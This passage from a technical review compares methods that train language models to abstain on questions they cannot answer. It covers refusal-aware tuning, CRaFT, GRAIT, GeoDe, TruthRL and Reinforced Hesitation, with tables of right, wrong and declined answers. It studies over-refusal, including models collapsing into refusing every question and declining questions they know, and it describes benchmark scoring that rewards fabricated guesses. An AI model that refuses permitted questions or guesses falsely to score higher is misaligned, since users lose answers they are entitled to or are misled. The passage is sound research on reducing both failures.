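Here $P_k$ is the share of the top $k$ answers that are right, and $R_k$ is the share of all right answers that fall in the top $k$. If four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the AP is the average of 1, 1 and 0.75, or about 0.92. With a random order, AP roughly equals accuracy. A higher AP can therefore come from answering more questions correctly, from using confidence to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or from both.

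Zhang and colleagues trained three models from 2023, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, on MMLU or on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. They trained on half of the subject areas and tested on new questions from both halves. The table gives AP in percent, first after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers and then after R-Tuning.

| Model | ParaRel, same subjects | ParaRel, new subjects | MMLU, same subjects | MMLU, new subjects |
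|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 92.9 → 93.2 | 68.4 → 69.4 | 24.2 → 25.0 | 26.1 → 24.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 93.3 → 93.6 | 78.1 → 74.6 | 58.2 → 59.1 | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 94.0 → 94.4 | 64.1 → 77.3 | 51.9 → 68.9 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points, and on new ones it lowered LLaMA-7B's score by 3.5 points. OpenLLaMA-3B's MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so they are weak evidence about the method. The three large gains are all for LLaMA-13B, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the method works better in larger models. They may be right, but in two of those cases the ordinary 13B model scored well below the ordinary 7B one, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

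After training on five datasets at once, R-Tuning had the higher AP on all five and on a sixth that was not in the training data. R-Tuning-U, the variant that sorts questions by entropy, also beat an ordinary model whose uncertainty was measured by sampling ten answers at test time. For LLaMA-13B on familiar ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning-U scored 95.4 and the ordinary model scored 89.4. But the ordinary model had scored 94.0 on the same test without sampling, so agreement between samples was a poor measure of uncertainty here.

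### How much the replacement version refuses

For the version that replaces the answer, Zhang and colleagues report how many questions the models answered and how many of those answers were right. The next table converts these figures to shares of all test questions.

| Model and test | Answered | Right | Wrong | Right after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, same subjects | 44% | 38% | 6% | 67% |
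| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new subjects | 30% | 23% | 7% | 42% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, same subjects | 43% | 24% | 18% | 43% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, same subjects | 10% | 4% | 5% | 33% |

In the first row, wrong answers fell from 33% to 6% of the questions, but right answers also fell from 67% to 38%. Much of the drop in right answers is due to the labels, which came from the pretrained model. That model got only 42% of these test questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 67%, probably more by teaching the model how to respond to this kind of question than by adding facts. R-Tuning therefore marked as unknown many training questions that the model could have answered by the end of training.

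Zhang and colleagues also tested models on questions with no right answer, such as why mice can catch cats. Models trained with the main version of R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of them, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%. But these test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### How many right answers make a question known

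Two other early methods sampled ten answers per question instead of one, so the researchers could choose how many had to be right for a question to count as known. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) required only one in their simplest version, a cutoff of 0.1. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) required all ten by default when they built their Idk datasets from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

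These rules label the same model very differently. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it will get ten out of ten only 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), so the rule of Cheng, Sun and colleagues would train it to refuse about 40% of such questions. It would train the model to refuse 89% of the questions it gets right 80% of the time. The 0.1 cutoff counts nearly all of these questions as known, but it also counts 40% of the questions that the model gets right only 5% of the time. Cheng, Sun and colleagues say that a high threshold gives a conservative model and a low one gives an aggressive model.

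Yang, Chern and colleagues also tried to avoid a single cutoff. In one version, the target begins with a confidence statement based on how many samples were right. In another, called Multisample, each of the ten samples becomes a training example, with "I don't know" replacing the wrong ones. A question with seven right samples contributes seven answers and three refusals, much like the training data for P(IK).

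They scored the results with an honesty score:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{prudence} + (1 - \text{over-conservativeness})\big).$$

Prudence measures how often the model declines questions it doesn't know, and over-conservativeness measures how often it declines questions it does know. A model that never declines scores 0 on both, which gives it an honesty score of 50%. Multisample had the highest honesty score but declined a small share of known questions. The version that states its confidence in words was the most accurate of the trained models, but it was less accurate than the model before this training.

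The honesty score can rank models in the wrong order. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, constructed two models that each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 20 wrong answers and scores 80%, while the second gives only 15 but scores 79.4%. This happens because the score classifies questions by whether the starting model knew the answer. It penalizes the second model for declining more of the questions the starting model knew, and doesn't fully credit it for answering some that the starting model had failed.

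Zhu, Ma and colleagues also cite results in which training on labels like these lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

### Two causes of over-refusal

Zhu, Ma and colleagues trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. The first, which they call a static conflict, arises when a model represents two questions with nearly identical internal vectors but gets one right and the other wrong. Training then teaches it to answer one and refuse the other, though it has little basis for telling them apart. To measure this, they matched each unknown question with the most similar known one. Many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

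Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the measurement. They argue that a small change in the vector can change correctness abruptly, while certainty changes smoothly. But the probability of the right token also changes smoothly, and only the model's top choice can change abruptly.

The second cause, a dynamic conflict, arises because training changes what the model can answer while the labels stay fixed. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions that it already answered almost perfectly, then scored it again on the whole training set. Scores rose for 69% of the MMLU questions that had initially scored below 0.5, but for only 12% of such questions in TriviaQA.

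These figures count any increase, including one from 0.10 to 0.11, so they don't mean that 69% of the unknown questions became known. The way the researchers measured correctness may explain much of the difference between the datasets. For MMLU, they used the probability of the right option, which almost any training will shift a little. For TriviaQA, they used the share of ten sampled answers that were right, which can change only in steps of a tenth.

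### CRaFT and GRAIT

Zhu, Ma and colleagues designed a method called CRaFT to remove both conflicts before training:

1. Score each training question for correctness and certainty. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between the ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already knows well, and measure how each correctness score changes.
3. Count questions at or above a correctness cutoff as known. From those below it, discard the ones whose scores rose, since the model may be able to answer them by the end of training.
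4. Keep the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown ones with the least certain answers.
5. Make "I don't know" the target for the unknown questions, and fine-tune the original model.

The fourth step makes the two groups easier to separate, but it also removes questions the model consistently gets wrong. If all ten answers to the Han Solo question are "Rogue One", the question counts as unknown but the model's certainty is high, so CRaFT would probably leave it out. The model then isn't trained to refuse questions of that kind.

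The following year, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, chose examples by their effect on the model's weights. For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. GRAIT uses this in four steps:

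1. Sort the questions into known and unknown by correctness, with a cutoff of 0.5.
2. For each unknown question $x$, compute the gradient $g(x)$ with "I don't know" as the target. Keep the questions whose gradients best match the average for all unknown questions, $\bar{g}_{\text{unknown}}$, because they should be the most efficient at teaching refusal.
3. Keep the known questions that the model most reliably answers correctly.
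4. Fine-tune the model, giving more weight to unknown questions that teach it to refuse other unknown questions without also teaching it to refuse known ones.

The weights in the last step depend on

$$I(x) = \big\langle g(x),\ \bar{g}_{\text{unknown}} - \bar{g}_{\text{known}} \big\rangle, \qquad \omega(x) \propto e^{I(x)/\tau}.$$

Here $\bar{g}_{\text{known}}$ is the average gradient that would push the model towards answering known questions with "I don't know", and $\tau$, set to 0.05, controls how much the weights differ. A question has a low weight if training on it would spread refusals to questions the model can answer.

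It is hard to teach a model to refuse questions it can't answer without also teaching it to refuse some that it can. On MMLU, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.886 between an example's influence on refusing unknown questions and its influence on refusing known ones, so the examples that best teach refusal also tend to teach over-refusal. They conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

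### Did the repairs reduce over-refusal?

Both groups judged their models by the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), which they define as a ratio of areas on a graph of right against wrong answers. It simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = P_c - \frac{P_{c,0}}{P_{w,0}}\,P_w,$$

where $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the shares of questions the trained model answers rightly and wrongly, and the zeros mark the starting model's shares. This is the familiar rule of subtracting $c$ points for a wrong answer, with $c$ set to the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers. Withholding answers at random always gives a score of zero. But a stricter cutoff can raise the score even when the model's judgement hasn't improved. In the invented example with 60 right and 40 wrong answers, the starting model goes from 0 to 30 just by withholding the 30 answers it was already least confident in.

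The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, in percent. Labels by correctness alone correspond to R-Tuning's replacement version.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 33% | 0 |
| Instruction to decline if unsure | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 25% | 15.7 |
| Labels by correctness alone | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 25% | 20.4 |
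| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 15% | 34.0 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 12% | 36.4 |

CRaFT was designed to reduce over-refusal, but here it declined more than twice as many questions as the method it was meant to fix. It also gave 10.6 points fewer right answers and 12 points fewer wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. THS subtracts about two points for each wrong answer in this test. If it subtracted one point instead, the last three rows would have nearly equal scores of 42.3, 43.7 and 43.5.

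CRaFT compares more favourably with the simple instruction. It answered slightly fewer questions than the instructed model (63% against 67%) but got more right and far fewer wrong, so it was better at choosing which answers to withhold. GRAIT's best result was with Llama 2 7B, where it cut wrong answers on MMLU from CRaFT's 36.4% to 27.1%, while right answers fell only from 43.9% to 43.5%.

The choice of known questions seems to matter as much as the choice of unknown ones. With the most reliable known questions, GRAIT produced the result in the table. With randomly chosen known questions, Llama 3 got 61.4% right and 20.5% wrong, for a THS of 20.0, about the same as when labeling by correctness alone. One plausible reason is that when the model always gets the known examples right, it learns to treat anything less certain as unknown. Removing the gradient-based weights changed the figures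 by less than a point.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers trained the models. For TriviaQA, Zhu, Ma and colleagues updated all the weights, and CRaFT reached a THS of 21.5 with Llama 3. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and their CRaFT model scored 2.0. GRAIT scored 18.5 in the same comparison, which is still below CRaFT's original score.

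Learning when to decline on one set of open questions didn't always carry over to another. After training on TriviaQA, Llama 3's THS on Natural Questions was 0.4 with CRaFT and −4.4 with GRAIT, no better than withholding answers at random. Before this training, the model scored 5.0 when told that it could decline.

### Discarding questions near the boundary

If doubtful labels cause the trouble, developers can leave out all the questions that are hard to classify. In their April 2026 paper, An and colleagues did this with a probe, in a method called GeoDe. They graded Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether it would be right. For the remaining questions, they computed

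$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

the distance from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to the probe's decision boundary. Positive values mean the probe predicts a right answer. They kept only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary on either side. The questions on the positive side kept their reference answers, and those on the other side got "I don't know" as the target.

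The probe was least reliable on the questions GeoDe discards. In the tenth of the data closest to the boundary, its AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance. Training Qwen3-8B on the nearest quarter instead of the farthest lowered its combined score on TriviaQA from 77.6 to 73.2. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% left too little data, and the score fell to 68.1.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of an answering score and an abstaining score, so it stays close to whichever is lower. Both count a question as known if the starting model answered it correctly. The answering score is high when the tuned model still answers the known questions correctly and gives few wrong answers. The abstaining score is high when the tuned model declines the unknown questions and few others. The table lists the answering, abstaining and combined scores in that order. For the GeoDe results, the probe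 reads the last token of the question.

| Model and test | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 77.3, 71.6, **74.4** | 80.9, 73.7, **77.1** |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 47.0, 78.1, **58.7** | 54.0, 78.4, **64.0** |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 69.9, 58.2, **63.5** | 81.9, 58.5, **68.3** |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 14.6, 96.1, **25.4** | 18.4, 94.8, **30.7** |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.8, 74.3, **75.0** | 77.7, 77.4, **77.6** |
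| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.3, 70.5, **58.7** | 54.3, 71.3, **61.6** |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 86.5, 45.1, **59.3** | 81.8, 47.2, **59.8** |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 12.6, 63.6, **21.0** | 13.0, 67.3, **21.7** |

GeoDe has the higher combined score in every row, including the three tests that were not part of its training, but the changes behind those scores are quite different. On TriviaQA, much of the gain may come from discarding doubtful questions, whatever method is used to identify them. A version of R-Tuning that kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong samples scored 76.2 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 77.6 for GeoDe and 75.6 for GeoDe when its probe used the end of the answer instead.

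On Natural Questions and SciQ (a set of science exam questions), Llama 3's gains came almost entirely from the answering score, which suggests less over-refusal. On SciQ, Qwen3-8B's answering score instead fell by 4.7 points, while its abstaining score rose by 2.1. Its combined score still went up because the abstaining score was the lower of the two.

SimpleQA consists of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. A model that can answer very few of them gets a high abstaining score almost automatically. If the starting model knows 7% of the answers, declining every question gives an abstaining score of 96. Llama 3's combined score rose by more than 5 points on this test because its very low answering score rose by 3.8 points.

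None of these scores gives coverage or risk. An and colleagues report the shares of right and wrong answers only for a separate test, in which the model also receives passages containing the answer. R-Tuning got 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong. GeoDe, with the probe at the end of the answer, got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong, so it lost two right answers for every wrong one it avoided. Its combined score was still higher (69.3 against 63.7). With distracting passages added, GeoDe gave more right answers than R-Tuning (53.4% against 50.4%) and fewer wrong ones (13.0% against 15.3%).

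The mix of known and unknown questions in the training data also affects how often a model declines to answer. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and found that raising the share of known questions increased both right and wrong answers. Two other groups (Zhu, Ma and colleagues; Zhu, Jiang and colleagues) used four unknown questions for every known one, which probably contributed to their models' high refusal rates.

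### Labels based on the question

The Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence took a different approach with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models. It based its "I don't know" labels first on the question itself, rather than on the model's failures.

The team collected passages from public sources and had a language model write six short factual questions about each, with answers. Filters removed or rewrote badly formed questions, and a further check confirmed that the passage supported each answer. A language model then judged whether each question could be answered reliably from public information without knowing which source it came from. For example, a question about the year a canal opened would keep its answer. A question about the calories in a snack bar would get the label "[IDK]" because the answer depends on the particular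 product and version, and a question that asks for a current statistic without giving a date would get the same label.

These labels are the same for every model in the family, from the smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, to the largest, with 375 billion. Training on them teaches a model to recognize underspecified questions. This is useful, but a model may also lack the knowledge to answer a clear question, and the labels don't identify those cases.

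The next step partly makes up for this. The team generated four responses to each question with a prompt that allowed abstention, and kept only the fully correct answers and the abstentions as training examples. The same question could supply both. A clear question could therefore contribute abstentions, but only if the generating model already chose to abstain. If all four responses were wrong answers, the question added no training examples, whereas R-Tuning would have used it to teach refusal.

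The team doesn't name the model that wrote these responses. They mainly used two models from other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, for their later fine-tuning data. If one of those also wrote the abstention examples, the K2-Horizon models learned to abstain where another model was unsure. Schulman described this mismatch for models that imitate a more knowledgeable one.

The largest K2-Horizon model abstains selectively. Before post-training, it answered 23.5% of the questions in AA-Omniscience correctly and, by calculation from the published scores, about 65% incorrectly. The released version answered 23.0% correctly and about 19% incorrectly. The share of questions it answered fell from roughly 88% to 42%, but it gave almost as many correct answers as before. Withholding answers at random would have removed about half of the correct ones.

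Most of this change came after reinforcement learning, in a final stage of fine-tuning on many kinds of data, so we can't tell from the scores how much the abstention examples contributed. The team also wrote those examples with AA-Omniscience's abstention prompt. The model may therefore abstain more readily on this benchmark than when a user words the same question differently.

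## Rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning

Refusal-aware tuning labels questions by whether the starting model can answer them, and these labels go out of date as the model changes during training. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, because a grader scores the current model's responses against a reference answer. If the model has learned the answer, some of its responses will be right and will outscore "I don't know". If it hasn't, "I don't know" can outscore its wrong answers.

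Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in three ways to measure how much fresh samples matter, and tested it on four sets of factual questions with retrieved passages in the prompt. Before training, the model answered 54% of the questions wrongly. Preference training (DPO) on a fixed set of pairs lowered this only to 51%. Collecting new pairs after each round lowered it to 32% by the third round, but it rose to 43% after the fourth. Reinforcement learning on samples from the current model lowered it to 19%. This model and the one from the best round of DPO both answered about 44% of the questions correctly, so the extra abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers.

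### The incentive to guess

Fresh samples are useful only if the scoring gives the model a reason to abstain. The usual rule awards one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model is picking a birthday at random with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

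Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why fabrication survives the later stages of training. Developers compare models on benchmarks that use the same rule. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher on nearly all of these tests than the one that abstains. Adding a few tests for fabrication wouldn't change that, so the researchers want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question.

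Let a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $\lambda = 4$, the threshold is 80%. The table shows the average reward for answering.

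| Chance of being right | No penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Benchmark designers can also choose a confidence threshold $t$ first and set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9.

Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough to make a model abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong, so at the higher penalties they would have scored better by never answering. But simply telling Llama 3 8B to decline if unsure made it decline a third of MMLU questions. Models may respond more readily to a direct instruction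 than to a stated penalty, although the two tests used different models and questions.

### How TruthRL favours abstention over a false answer

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, builds the penalty into training, with $\lambda = 1$. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same question. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

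$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one false answer. Their rewards are 0 and −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and the model becomes more likely to abstain. A two-level reward would give −1 to everything except a right answer. Both responses would then earn −1, so their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The next table gives the advantages for this group and two larger ones.

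| Group of responses | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Abstention, two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 1 wrong | – | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 | −1.00 |

With a three-level reward, abstaining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones among the model's current samples, and less likely when the reverse is true. This amounts to a 50% threshold. With a two-level reward, abstaining never has a positive advantage. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the two-level reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero.

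TruthRL trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. With retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of the questions, while its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without passages, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across the four question sets, while its right answers barely changed, from 32.1% to 31.0%. The two-level reward produced more right answers (36.7%) but also more wrong ones (63.3%). The drop in wrong answers under TruthRL is large, but only a comparison between models that answer the same share of questions can show how much of it comes from better judgement.

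Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$ points, the model should answer when $p - (1-p) > a$, so the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. The table gives results on CRAG with retrieved passages.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

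Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is best, but their main score also gives abstention zero points, which favours a model trained with that reward. A developer who considers false answers more harmful could reasonably choose the reward in the last row.

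Fixed labels from the 256-sample rule lowered the average score under the three-level reward but raised it from 4.5 to 11.7 under the two-level reward, presumably because the two-level reward alone gave the model no incentive to abstain.

The grader mattered as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple set of rules, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on nearly all the rest. The published score implies that it answered almost none correctly. If the rules rejected many correct answers because of their wording, abstaining would have earned more reward on average than answering, even on questions the model knew.

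In earlier work, *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They sampled several answers to each question and built a preference pair from them. If all the answers were right, they ranked a right answer above a refusal. If only some were right, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and if none were, they ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to score the language model's responses during reinforcement learning. With Llama 2 7B, wrong answers to arithmetic questions fell from 59% to 12%, while right answers fell only from 36% to 32%.

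Xu and colleagues also tried giving the +1, 0 and −1 rewards directly, which left 32% of the arithmetic answers wrong and only 28% right. Wei and colleagues later found the opposite, with RLKF doing worse than direct rewards. In their tests of Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval, RLKF gave more wrong answers than TruthRL (34.7%) and fewer right ones (24.9%). The two comparisons used different models, tasks and training algorithms, but RLKF has the clear disadvantage that its reward model learns where the starting model's knowledge ends and doesn't change as that boundary moves.

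### Changing the penalty

TruthRL's threshold of 50% is too low for some uses. Reinforced Hesitation keeps the three reward levels but lets the developer choose the penalty $\lambda$. Mohamadi and colleagues, who developed the method, first tested it on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each of six penalties from 0 to 20.

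With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers below 2%. These models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they were not withholding answers at random. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

The results were less clear for Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Some figures here are calculated from the published ones.

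| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 lowered the share of right answers by about 26 percentage points. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the model trained with that penalty still scores best of the three, at about 35 per 100 questions, compared with 25 for the second model and −25 for the first.

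Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained one model with a different penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the range, compared with 34 for the separate models. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which works best if a single model can adjust to the penalty given in each question.

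Separate models can at least be used together. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem to the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one after each abstention. This solved 90.0% of the problems in an average of 1.6 attempts, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty. Asking the same model again after it abstains is simpler. On the logic puzzles, allowing the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts raised its right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. But abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so wrong or badly formatted answers must have risen from about 3% to 7%.

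### Rewarding agreement, and questions with no answer

In TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation, a response is either an answer or an abstention. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025), the model answers every question and adds "sure" or "unsure". At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

During training, the model writes ten responses to a question, and a smaller model groups the answers by meaning. A response gets the confidence reward if it includes "sure" and its answer belongs to a group of at least five, or if it includes "unsure" and its group is smaller. Five of the ten invented answers to the Han Solo question were "Rogue One" and two were "Solo". A "Rogue One" response therefore gets the confidence reward with "sure", even though the answer is wrong, while a "Solo" response gets it with "unsure". A separate accuracy reward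 goes only to "Solo" responses. If that reward makes "Solo" more common, its group may grow to five, and "Solo" responses will then get the confidence reward with "sure" instead.

The accuracy reward is essential because without it, the model labelled almost everything "unsure". It could get the full confidence reward by giving a different wrong answer each time and labelling them all "unsure".

An and Xu trained models on ParaRel. The table shows Llama 3 8B's combined score for answering and abstaining, which is also the measure used in the GeoDe tests. The method in the third row also uses reinforcement learning, but its signal comes from the semantic entropy of the whole question.

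| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning on semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on semantic entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Reward for each answer's confidence | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning was best on the kind of question it was trained on but much worse on the others, mainly because it refused to answer too often. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement from the second row to the fourth came from switching to reinforcement learning. The reward for each answer's confidence added less there, though it accounted for more than half of the improvement on Natural Questions.

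*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) addresses a different reason to abstain. Its unanswerable questions are clear but leave out information needed to answer them. For example, a problem might ask for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. On these questions, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and correctly identifying what is missing earns another 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1.

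Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on examples and then training it with reinforcement learning raised its refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%, compared with 51.9% after fine-tuning alone. After both stages, the model correctly identified the missing information in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and over-refusal rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. Removing the penalty for declining answerable questions raised refusals of unanswerable questions to 82.4%, but it also raised over-refusal to 36.2%.

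These rewards teach a model to detect faults in the question, as the labels for K2-Horizon do, rather than to admit that it lacks knowledge. On an answerable question, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so a model that recognizes the question as answerable should guess, however little it knows. The method also needs a list of unanswerable questions, though that list doesn't depend on the model.

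### How a model can learn to refuse everything

A model earns the most points by abstaining when its chance of being correct is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can fail to teach the model this rule and can instead push it towards refusing every question, including those it knows well.

Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on half of the questions and 20% likely on the other half. With $\lambda = 4$, answering earns 0.5 on an easy question and −3 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. But a model that starts by answering everything averages −1.25, and training can go wrong from there:

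1. The hard questions lose more than the easy ones gain, so the overall pressure is towards answering less.
2. If the model decides whether to answer using a signal that all the questions share, this pressure also lowers its probability of answering the easy ones.
3. As answers become rare, fewer samples contain one, so training has less and less evidence that answering the easy questions would pay.
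4. The part of the training that should hold the model near its starting point weakens at the same rate.

That part is a penalty on the difference between the current model's response probabilities and the starting model's. Researchers call it a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the difference. Let $a$ be the probability of answering, and write it as $a = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ can be any number. For a single question, a small change in $v$ changes the training objective $J$ at the rate

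$$\frac{dJ}{dv} = a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

Here $m$ is the average reward for answering, $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second pulls the model back toward its starting point. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at $a = 0.5$. At $a = 0.0001$ it is about 0.0001, so neither term pushes the model much in either direction.

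The pull weakens because the KL penalty is an average over the current model's responses. When the model refuses nearly every time, the answers it no longer gives hardly affect that average. If the starting model answered 88% of the time, a model that always refuses receives a penalty of only $\ln(1/0.12) \approx 2.1$ before weighting, or about 0.02 points with $\beta = 0.01$. Averaging over the starting model's responses instead would keep the pull from weakening, but that is not the usual practice.

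The collapse is easy to miss, because the average reward rises from −1.25 towards zero and the training curve appears to show improvement.

Che and colleagues show that the collapse needs three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and abstention must be one of the actions the model chooses during training. Removing any one condition prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, answering the same questions earns 0.8 and −0.6, an average gain of 0.1, so the first condition fails.

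### How group comparison can erase the penalty

GRPO adds a second problem when answers become rare, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. With $\lambda = 4$, the wrong answer earns −4, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so its advantage is −3.5/1.32 = −2.65. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward, mean and standard deviation are all a quarter as large, so the advantage is still −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +2.65.

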